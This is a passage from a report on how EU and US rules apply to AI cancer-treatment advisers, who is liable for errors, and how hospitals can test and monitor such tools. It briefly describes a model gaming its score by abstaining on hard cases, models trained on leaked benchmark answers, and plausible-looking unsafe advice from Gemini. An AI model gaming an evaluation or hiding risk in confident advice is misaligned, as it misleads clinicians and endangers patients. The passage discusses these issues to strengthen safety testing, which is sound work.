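The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It generally treats AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device that needs an independent assessment. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the realistic ways a product could fail also count towards the classification, so a modest description of the product may not keep it out of the high-risk category.

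For AI in medical devices, these duties start on 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU postponed them by a year through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, the date is 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies.

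American and European device rules both depend on what the maker intends the product to do. An oncologist who pastes Helen's record into an ordinary chatbot may therefore be using a product that no regulator has assessed for that purpose.

### Two tools for Helen

Suppose Helen's hospital is considering one product that finds and quotes guideline passages and another that reads her whole record and recommends a single regimen. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to each.

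| | Quotes passages | Names one regimen |
|---|---|---|
| Output for Helen | ESMO's text on left-sided tumours with normal RAS and BRAF | "FOLFIRI with cetuximab" |
| United States | Probably not a device, if it is for clinicians and shows its sources | Probably a device, because FOLFOX with cetuximab is also appropriate |
| European Union | May not be a device if it only searches; probably a device if it uses her record to select advice for her | A device, at least class IIa and possibly class III |

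The second tool's status under US rules depends heavily on the format of its answer. If the developer added FOLFOX with cetuximab as a second option, the tool would give a ranked list, which the FDA accepts under the third criterion. The model would be the same, and a busy doctor might still choose the first regimen on the list. The developer would also have to meet the fourth criterion, under which the doctor needs to see which facts led to the recommendation. This is harder for a model that draws on a long record.

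The exception for single recommendations may also be wider than its wording suggests. One of the FDA's examples is software that names a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors often have more than one reasonable antibiotic to choose from, so a cancer software company could argue that its product should qualify too. The FDA would probably have an easier case against a tool that also read Helen's scans, because it would fail the first criterion whatever form its answer took.

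### Who is liable for a mistake?

Device rules determine which products regulators oversee, but not who has to compensate a patient harmed by a model's bad advice. The patient might sue the doctor for careless treatment, the hospital for choosing or installing the software badly, or the developer for selling a defective product.

US law has not settled how to divide liability for errors between clinicians and software makers. On the panel that Gallagher reported, Johnetta Blakely, an oncologist and executive at Tennessee Oncology, said that she should be responsible for any order with her name on it, but that it was unclear whether software makers would also be liable.

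Contracts can shift liability for errors before any dispute reaches court. Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology told the panel that his organisation's recent contract with Anthropic places no liability on the vendor. Such a term generally can't stop an injured patient from suing the vendor, because the patient never agreed to it. But it could stop a practice from recovering from the vendor what it had to pay the patient.

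EU legislation goes further. The 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The patient still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can presume either or both in some technically complex cases. A defect may be hard to define in a model that people expect to be wrong occasionally.

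### Should developers bear more of the burden?

In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers urged the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In a 2024 survey of oncologists, described in the National Cancer Institute's *Survey Reveals Oncologists' Views*, 90.7% said that developers should bear responsibility for medical-legal problems with AI, although some wanted doctors or hospitals to share it. Only 27.9% felt confident that they could spot a biased model.

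Doctors and hospitals have an interest in this argument, since they would otherwise pay. But the argument is strong when a developer can find an error by testing and a doctor can't see it. For example, a doctor couldn't easily notice that an upgrade had made a model more likely to recommend treatment without enough information, as happened with Gemini. A developer that had to pay for such mistakes would have a stronger reason to test for them first.

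Development may also be split between two companies, one that makes the underlying model and one that builds the medical product. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA assigned evaluation of the finished device to its manufacturer, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also asked how the manufacturer could detect and respond to changes in the underlying model.

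There are good arguments against putting the whole burden on developers. A developer can't examine Helen or correct a hospital record that contains an old test result. OpenEvidence's executive told the panel that her product fails mainly when a badly framed question retrieves the wrong sources, which the doctor may be able to prevent. Doctors who faced no consequences might also check less carefully. Heavier duties on developers could keep useful products off the market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment, though it represents developers as well as healthcare companies.

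It would be fairer to assign responsibility according to where the error arose. In the earlier example, the carboplatin dose was too high because the software used last year's creatinine. If the software ignored the date on the result, the developer should have found the fault. If the hospital's own system sent the old result without a date, the hospital is more to blame. If the screen showed a clear warning and the oncologist prescribed the dose anyway, the oncologist is mostly responsible.

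To apply this approach, a court would need a record of what the software received, what it displayed and which version was running. Without that record, the doctor's signature on the prescription may be the clearest evidence. Puneeth Indurlal of American Oncology Network told the panel that practices shouldn't adopt a tool whose recommendations they can't trace.

### Do the rules require evidence that patients benefit?

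The European device rules come closest to requiring proof of patient benefit. They require a clinical evaluation, including evidence of clinical benefit, so a high exam score wouldn't be enough. But the definition of benefit includes a positive effect on how doctors manage patients, so a developer may not have to show that patients live longer or have fewer side effects. The AI Act adds requirements for accuracy and oversight but no separate test of patient benefit.

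In the United States, the FDA is still deciding what evidence to expect for devices that use generative AI. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August to collect comments, which were due by 19 October. One proposal is to evaluate these devices in two stages, somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the first stage as benchmarking, which tests knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour.

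In the second stage, "clinical confirmation", a developer would look for problems that benchmarks miss. The developer might run the device on old patient records, test it on live cases without its answers affecting care, have clinicians judge its answers, or follow patients in a prospective study. Only a prospective study could show directly whether the advice changes patient outcomes, and the FDA presents it as one option among several. Benchmark results would count as part of the evidence, but the FDA hasn't set a passing score.

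The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in the past. A final policy could take years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and Covington notes that the main guidance documents came years later.

None of this would apply to software that meets the four criteria for exclusion. The FDA recommends that developers of such software describe their validation studies to doctors, but it sets no minimum result and doesn't check the studies before sale. A tool that gives Helen's oncologist a ranked list of regimens could therefore reach the clinic before any regulator has tested its advice, and the hospital's own test might be the first independent one.

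## How should a hospital test a model before and during use?

A hospital that runs the first independent test of a cancer tool has no official procedure to follow, but it can build its own from published frameworks for medical AI. One framework, DECIDE-AI, is a checklist for reporting the first small studies of a decision support system in live care. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it covers clinical usefulness, safety, human factors (how people use the system in practice) and preparation for larger trials. A cardiology review, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, places such studies fourth of six stages, which run from tests on old records to surveillance after release. The early stages put no patients at risk, so a hospital should try to find as many errors as possible during them.

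### Define one task and its users

A test needs a narrowly defined task, because a good result on one task doesn't carry over to another. In the radiotherapy study by Ehsan and colleagues, for example, the same chatbots summarised notes well but planned treatment badly. "Help with cancer care" is too vague to test, but Helen's hospital could test how well a model proposes first-line drug treatment for adults with metastatic colorectal cancer, for oncologists preparing a tumour board. The DECIDE-AI checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, similarly requires researchers to describe the condition, the patients, the users, current practice and the tool's place in care.

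The hospital should also record the model version, the prompt, the guideline documents and any confidence threshold used in the test. It needs a rule for counting abstentions, because if it leaves them out, a model that declines every difficult case will score very well.

### Grade errors by the harm they could do

Before anyone sees the model's answers, specialists should list the errors that could hurt a patient and grade them. Grading afterwards makes it tempting to excuse a mistake by a model that people already like. The list should include omissions as well as wrong advice. These are invented examples for metastatic colorectal cancer:

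| Possible harm | Wrong advice | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: death or lasting damage | Full-dose fluorouracil for a patient who lacks the enzyme that breaks it down | No referral to a liver surgeon when the metastases might be removable |
| Moderate: extra treatment needed | An unnecessary liver biopsy that causes bleeding | No plan for treating diarrhoea caused by irinotecan |
| Mild: brief discomfort or inconvenience | An unnecessary blood test | No advice on skin care during cetuximab treatment |

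The grades can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each model answers the same 300 cases, and the hospital gives 1 penalty point for a mild error, 8 for a moderate one and 24 for a severe one:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 282 (94%) | 270 (90%) |
| Mild errors | 6 | 26 |
| Moderate errors | 4 | 3 |
| Severe errors | 8 | 1 |
| Penalty points | 6 + 32 + 192 = 230 | 26 + 24 + 24 = 74 |

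Model A is more accurate but makes eight times as many severe errors. Model B would have the lower penalty even if a severe error counted only three times as much as a mild one.

The weights of 1, 8 and 24 come from *First, do NOHARM* (2025), the main benchmark of harmful medical advice, which uses them because the ranking of models stayed stable around those values. They don't mean that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. Other tests use different weights. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which tests whether models recognise patients who need prompt attention, counts a missed serious case seven times as heavily as a needless alarm. A hospital should therefore always report the number of severe errors next to the weighted score.

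### What NOHARM found

The NOHARM benchmark uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated the possible actions, 4,249 across all the cases. A model could lose marks for recommending a harmful action or omitting a necessary one. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

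The latest version of the study, from 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst system's advice.

These percentages don't show how often patients would be harmed. The program that marked the answers often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. Oncology wasn't one of the ten specialties, although some of the patients had cancer.

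One patient was a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma who had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her doctor asked whether she could continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested cautiously trying nivolumab again, with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent a reaction. Its plan was detailed and included a warning about the risk, so a doctor in a hurry could easily have accepted it.

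The clinical tools did better than the general-purpose models in NOHARM, the reverse of the result in the Nature Medicine study. The two studies used different tasks, tools and marking, so a hospital can't use either ranking to determine which product will be safer for its own task. Even a specialised tool can make a severe error. In September 2026, UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* reported that OpenEvidence had given a dangerously high drug dose.

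Agreement with guidelines does not establish safety either. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. The model's advice on managing patients matched local guidelines in 99% of the records, but in 7.8% it included an actively harmful recommendation.

### Test on consecutive local records

The first test should use every eligible patient from a recent period, such as the last 300 people whose first-line treatment the tumour board discussed. Someone choosing cases by hand will tend to pick tidy ones with a clear answer. The test should also include patients with missing diagnostic information, whom HemaGuide's developers excluded, because the hospital will see such patients in its clinic.

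Real records are also long. In the CancerGUIDE study, Unell and colleagues tested eight versions of six models on the records of 121 patients with lung cancer, which averaged almost 55,000 characters, or about 30 pages. Oncologists had traced each patient's path through NCCN's guideline to a treatment. The best models chose the same treatment in only 36% of cases, and the worst in 11%. Even two oncologists who independently annotated the same 11 records agreed on only seven. A hospital should therefore have two specialists set the reference answers for at least some of its cases, and allow more than one acceptable treatment.

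Each record must stop at the decision. If Helen's file includes the letter written after the tumour board met, the model can copy FOLFIRI and cetuximab from it. The hospital should also keep its test cases private. NOHARM simulated cheating by giving one model the published cases with their answers and training another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

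Another useful check is to change a detail that shouldn't matter. The NOHARM study used ten variants of each case with changes of this kind, such as adding an old, irrelevant illness. If adding a childhood appendix operation to Helen's record made a model drop cetuximab, its advice for her would be unreliable even if the original answer was right.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the model makes no severe errors in 300 cases. The true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% confidence limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

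(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 300 = 1%

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases. The table applies the rule to a service that makes 5,000 recommendations a year.

| Cases with no severe error | Upper limit on the true rate | Severe errors a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 500 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

So a hospital could find no severe errors in 300 test cases and still have 50 a year in use. If the test finds one severe error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or 79 a year.

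The rule also assumes that the reviewers notice every severe error. If they noticed only about half, as cancer specialists did with the errors planted in discharge summaries, finding no severe errors in 300 cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

Larger tests are expensive. CancerGUIDE's oncologists took an average of 46.5 minutes per record and cost $500 an hour. At that rate, 300 records would take about 230 hours and cost about $116,000. A hospital could reduce the work by having specialists grade a few hundred cases in full and using software to check thousands more for a few severe errors, such as recommending cetuximab without a RAS result.

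### Break the results down

An overall score can hide a dangerous weakness, such as GPT-5's lower exam score on gynaecological cancers. Omissions can also cluster in one kind of case. In *IatroBench* (2026), which rates the harm of a model's omissions from 0 to 4, GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several scenarios but 4 on one about harm reduction.

A cancer centre should report the model's results separately by cancer type, stage and line of therapy. It should also report them separately for patients for whom the usual treatment is more likely to be wrong, such as people who are frail or have poor kidney function, and compare results by age, sex, ethnicity and language.

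Small patient groups need extra test cases. If only 30 of the 300 patients had rectal cancer and the model made no severe errors on them, its true severe error rate for that group could still be as high as 10%. The hospital could add older rectal cancer records, but it should report them separately so that they don't distort the overall rate. If it can't find enough cases, it can leave those patients out of the first release.

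### Decide which answers to show

A hospital can show only the model's recommendations that are likely to be right and send the other cases to an oncologist without a recommendation. To do this, it needs an estimate of how likely each recommendation is to be right and a threshold for showing it.

Unell and colleagues used consistency to estimate how likely each recommendation was to be correct. They ran each model ten times on the same record and measured how often it recommended the same treatment and followed the same path through the guideline. They also measured how often different models agreed. A simple statistical model, trained on cases that the oncologists had annotated, then combined these measurements into a score for each recommendation.

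The score's AUROC averaged 0.804, which means that a randomly chosen correct recommendation would score higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement between different models was the most useful signal. The result is promising but uncertain, because the researchers kept only 30% of the data for testing, or roughly 36 patients. The average also includes Llama 3.3, which was wrong so often that its errors were easy to predict.

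The hospital would have to check on its own patients whether answers with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time, because a high AUROC doesn't mean that they are.

Checking a model's consistency doesn't catch errors that it repeats every time. If Helen's record contained an out-of-date RAS result, all ten runs might recommend the same unsuitable drug. In CancerGUIDE, only about 40% of the errors occurred at the five points where the model's answers disagreed most often. For DeepSeek-R1, consistency had almost no relation to whether the treatment was right. Comparing several models helps, but they can also agree on a wrong answer.

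The signal can raise false alarms too. A model that recommended FOLFOX with cetuximab for Helen five times and FOLFIRI with cetuximab five times would look unreliable, although both regimens are acceptable. Counting equivalent regimens as one answer would fix this.

### What a threshold costs

The next table shows invented results for 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, with a confidence score about as good as CancerGUIDE's. It assumes an oncologist spends 46.5 minutes on each case without a recommendation.

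| Threshold | Recommendations shown | Wrong ones shown | Cases sent to an oncologist | Oncologist's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 hours |
| Moderate | 800 | 40 | 200 | 155 hours |
| Strict | 500 | 15 | 500 | 388 hours |

The moderate threshold withholds 60 wrong recommendations and requires about 2.6 hours of work for each. The strict threshold withholds another 25, but each of those requires about nine hours, because the model was right in most of the extra cases. An oncologist who already knows the patient would need less time, and the hospital would have to do all this work anyway without the tool.

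The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong recommendation could cause. A hospital might accept a low threshold for choosing between equivalent regimens but send every case involving possible liver surgery to a specialist. Clinicians still have to review the recommendations that meet the threshold, and automation bias could make them less careful if the screen labels an answer "high confidence".

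### Run the tool silently on live cases

Testing on old records can't show whether the tool will work with the hospital's live systems. Laboratory results may arrive late, scanned letters may not load, and today's patients may differ from last year's. A silent-mode test can reveal these problems before anyone acts on the output. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, adds that silent tests can expose a badly chosen set of old cases, such as one that excluded patients based on facts that weren't known when the decision was made.

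*The silent trial* describes a model, not an LLM, built to detect blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format all differed from the development data. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUROC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests.

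A cancer tool could fail for similar reasons, for example if a laboratory changed the layout of its RAS reports. During the silent period, the hospital should therefore record missing data, delays and patients outside the tool's intended use, as well as wrong answers.

A service making 5,000 recommendations a year would collect 300 cases in about three weeks and 3,000 in about seven months. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a model for six months, covering 1,052 admissions, to predict how long children with heart disease would stay in hospital. It reported the results month by month (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*), which makes it easier to spot a decline that a six-month average would hide.

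Hospitals have to choose their own length and pass mark for silent trials. A 2026 review found little guidance on these trials and wide variation in how researchers run them, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

Hiding the tool's output from the treating team also creates an ethical problem, because the output might flag an abnormal DPYD result that everyone else has missed in a patient about to start fluorouracil. The hospital should appoint a clinician outside the team to read the output promptly and warn the team of such findings. Another option is to reveal the advice as soon as the team has recorded its decision, as Buhr and colleagues did with their tumour board. This protects patients, but the team may start to rely on the later check.

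### Compare teams with and without the tool

The next step is to test whether the tool improves clinicians' decisions. A hospital could copy the design used in part of the NOHARM study. The researchers asked 101 generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. They varied the order so that practice or tiredness wouldn't favour one condition.

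Physicians using GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those using conventional resources, but they often left out the model's good recommendations. Adding all of its recommendations to their plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's. A hospital should therefore score the clinician's final plan.

The Kenyan record review also found that 67 of the harmful recommendations appeared in the final documentation. In 118 visits, the clinician fully removed a risk that had been in the original notes. These counts point towards a net benefit but don't establish one, because one severe new error could outweigh several minor corrections. The review also had no comparison group working without the tool.

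A cancer centre could first test the model on past cases, then randomly choose which oncologists use it or in which clinic weeks it is available. Reviewers who don't know which plans involved the model would count severe errors and omissions. The centre should also record how long each decision took and why clinicians rejected advice. A review of AI in radiotherapy, *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, recommends studying from the outset how clinicians override or act on advice, instead of waiting until a model has proved accurate.

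### Release it in stages

A limited release keeps the number of exposed patients small while staff learn how the tool behaves. Helen's hospital might begin with three oncologists and one cancer type, and have a pharmacist check every plan. After that, it could add more oncologists, and then patients receiving later lines of therapy.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a small release at a European university hospital, where 28 physicians in nine specialties spent one month using an assistant built into their record system. Their 482 conversations with it were mostly to summarise records, find information and draft notes. These low-risk tasks are a sensible place to start.

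Such a pilot can show whether doctors use the tool and where it gets in their way, but it is too small to establish safety. Even if none of the 482 conversations had contained a severe error, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the severe error rate at about 0.6%, or about 31 severe errors a year in a service making 5,000 recommendations a year. If doctors used the tool mainly for summaries, the hospital should not treat the pilot as a test of treatment advice.

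### Monitor it and retest after every change

Once the model is in use, specialists should review a random sample of its recommendations every month. The sample should include some with high confidence scores, because a confidence threshold won't catch errors that the model makes consistently. Relying on staff to report problems would miss most omissions, because staff don't see the advice that the model failed to give.

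Severe errors are too rare to give a reliable early warning. If a tool makes them in 0.5% of recommendations and reviewers check 100 recommendations a month, the reviewers would see at least one severe error in about 39% of months. If the rate doubled to 1%, they would see at least one in about 63% of months, so they could take a long time to notice the change. Hospitals should therefore also track more common events, such as moderate errors, missing laboratory results, abstentions and advice that clinicians reject. If clinicians suddenly reject less advice, the model may have improved or they may have stopped checking it.

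A hospital should retest whenever the model, prompt or guideline changes. A new model can be worse at the hospital's task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro on NCCN guideline items. Small changes to a prompt can also affect safety. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that adding a brief safety reminder cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models. In NOHARM, instructions to be thorough helped the general-purpose models but tended not to help the clinical tools, which probably already had detailed instructions, so a prompt that makes one product safer could make another worse.

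When a guideline changes, the hospital has to update the test as well as the tool. After encorafenib moved into first-line treatment, a hospital using an old answer key would have marked the new recommendation wrong and given credit to an outdated tool.

For each retest, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same private cases and examine every case where only the new version makes a severe error, because a better average score doesn't make a new fatal error acceptable. It should then run the new version silently for a short period, since an update can also break the connection to the hospital's records. To make this possible, the contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model and let the hospital keep the old version until the retest is finished.

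### Fix in advance what stops use

The hospital should agree on its stopping rules before release. Once staff depend on a tool and managers have paid for it, they will find it easier to explain away a bad result. Reasonable triggers for an immediate pause would be:

- a severe error by the tool reaches a patient's treatment plan
- moderate errors in the monthly sample exceed a limit set before release
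- the supplier changes the model without notice
- laboratory results stop reaching the tool, or reach it without dates
- a guideline change makes one of its recommendations unsafe

The hospital can pause the tool only for the affected task. If the tool mishandles second-line treatment, it may still be safe for summarising records. One named clinician who isn't responsible for the project's success should have the authority to stop the tool immediately, and the hospital should restart it only after repeating the relevant tests.

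There is little evidence on which stopping rules work best. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health services oversee AI, found many calls for clear ownership and plans for retiring models, but few studies of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them. Hospitals that publish their stopping rules and the reasons for each pause would help others set better ones. Hospitals should also schedule occasional clinics without the tool, because a pause is only practical if oncologists and pharmacists can still do the work themselves.
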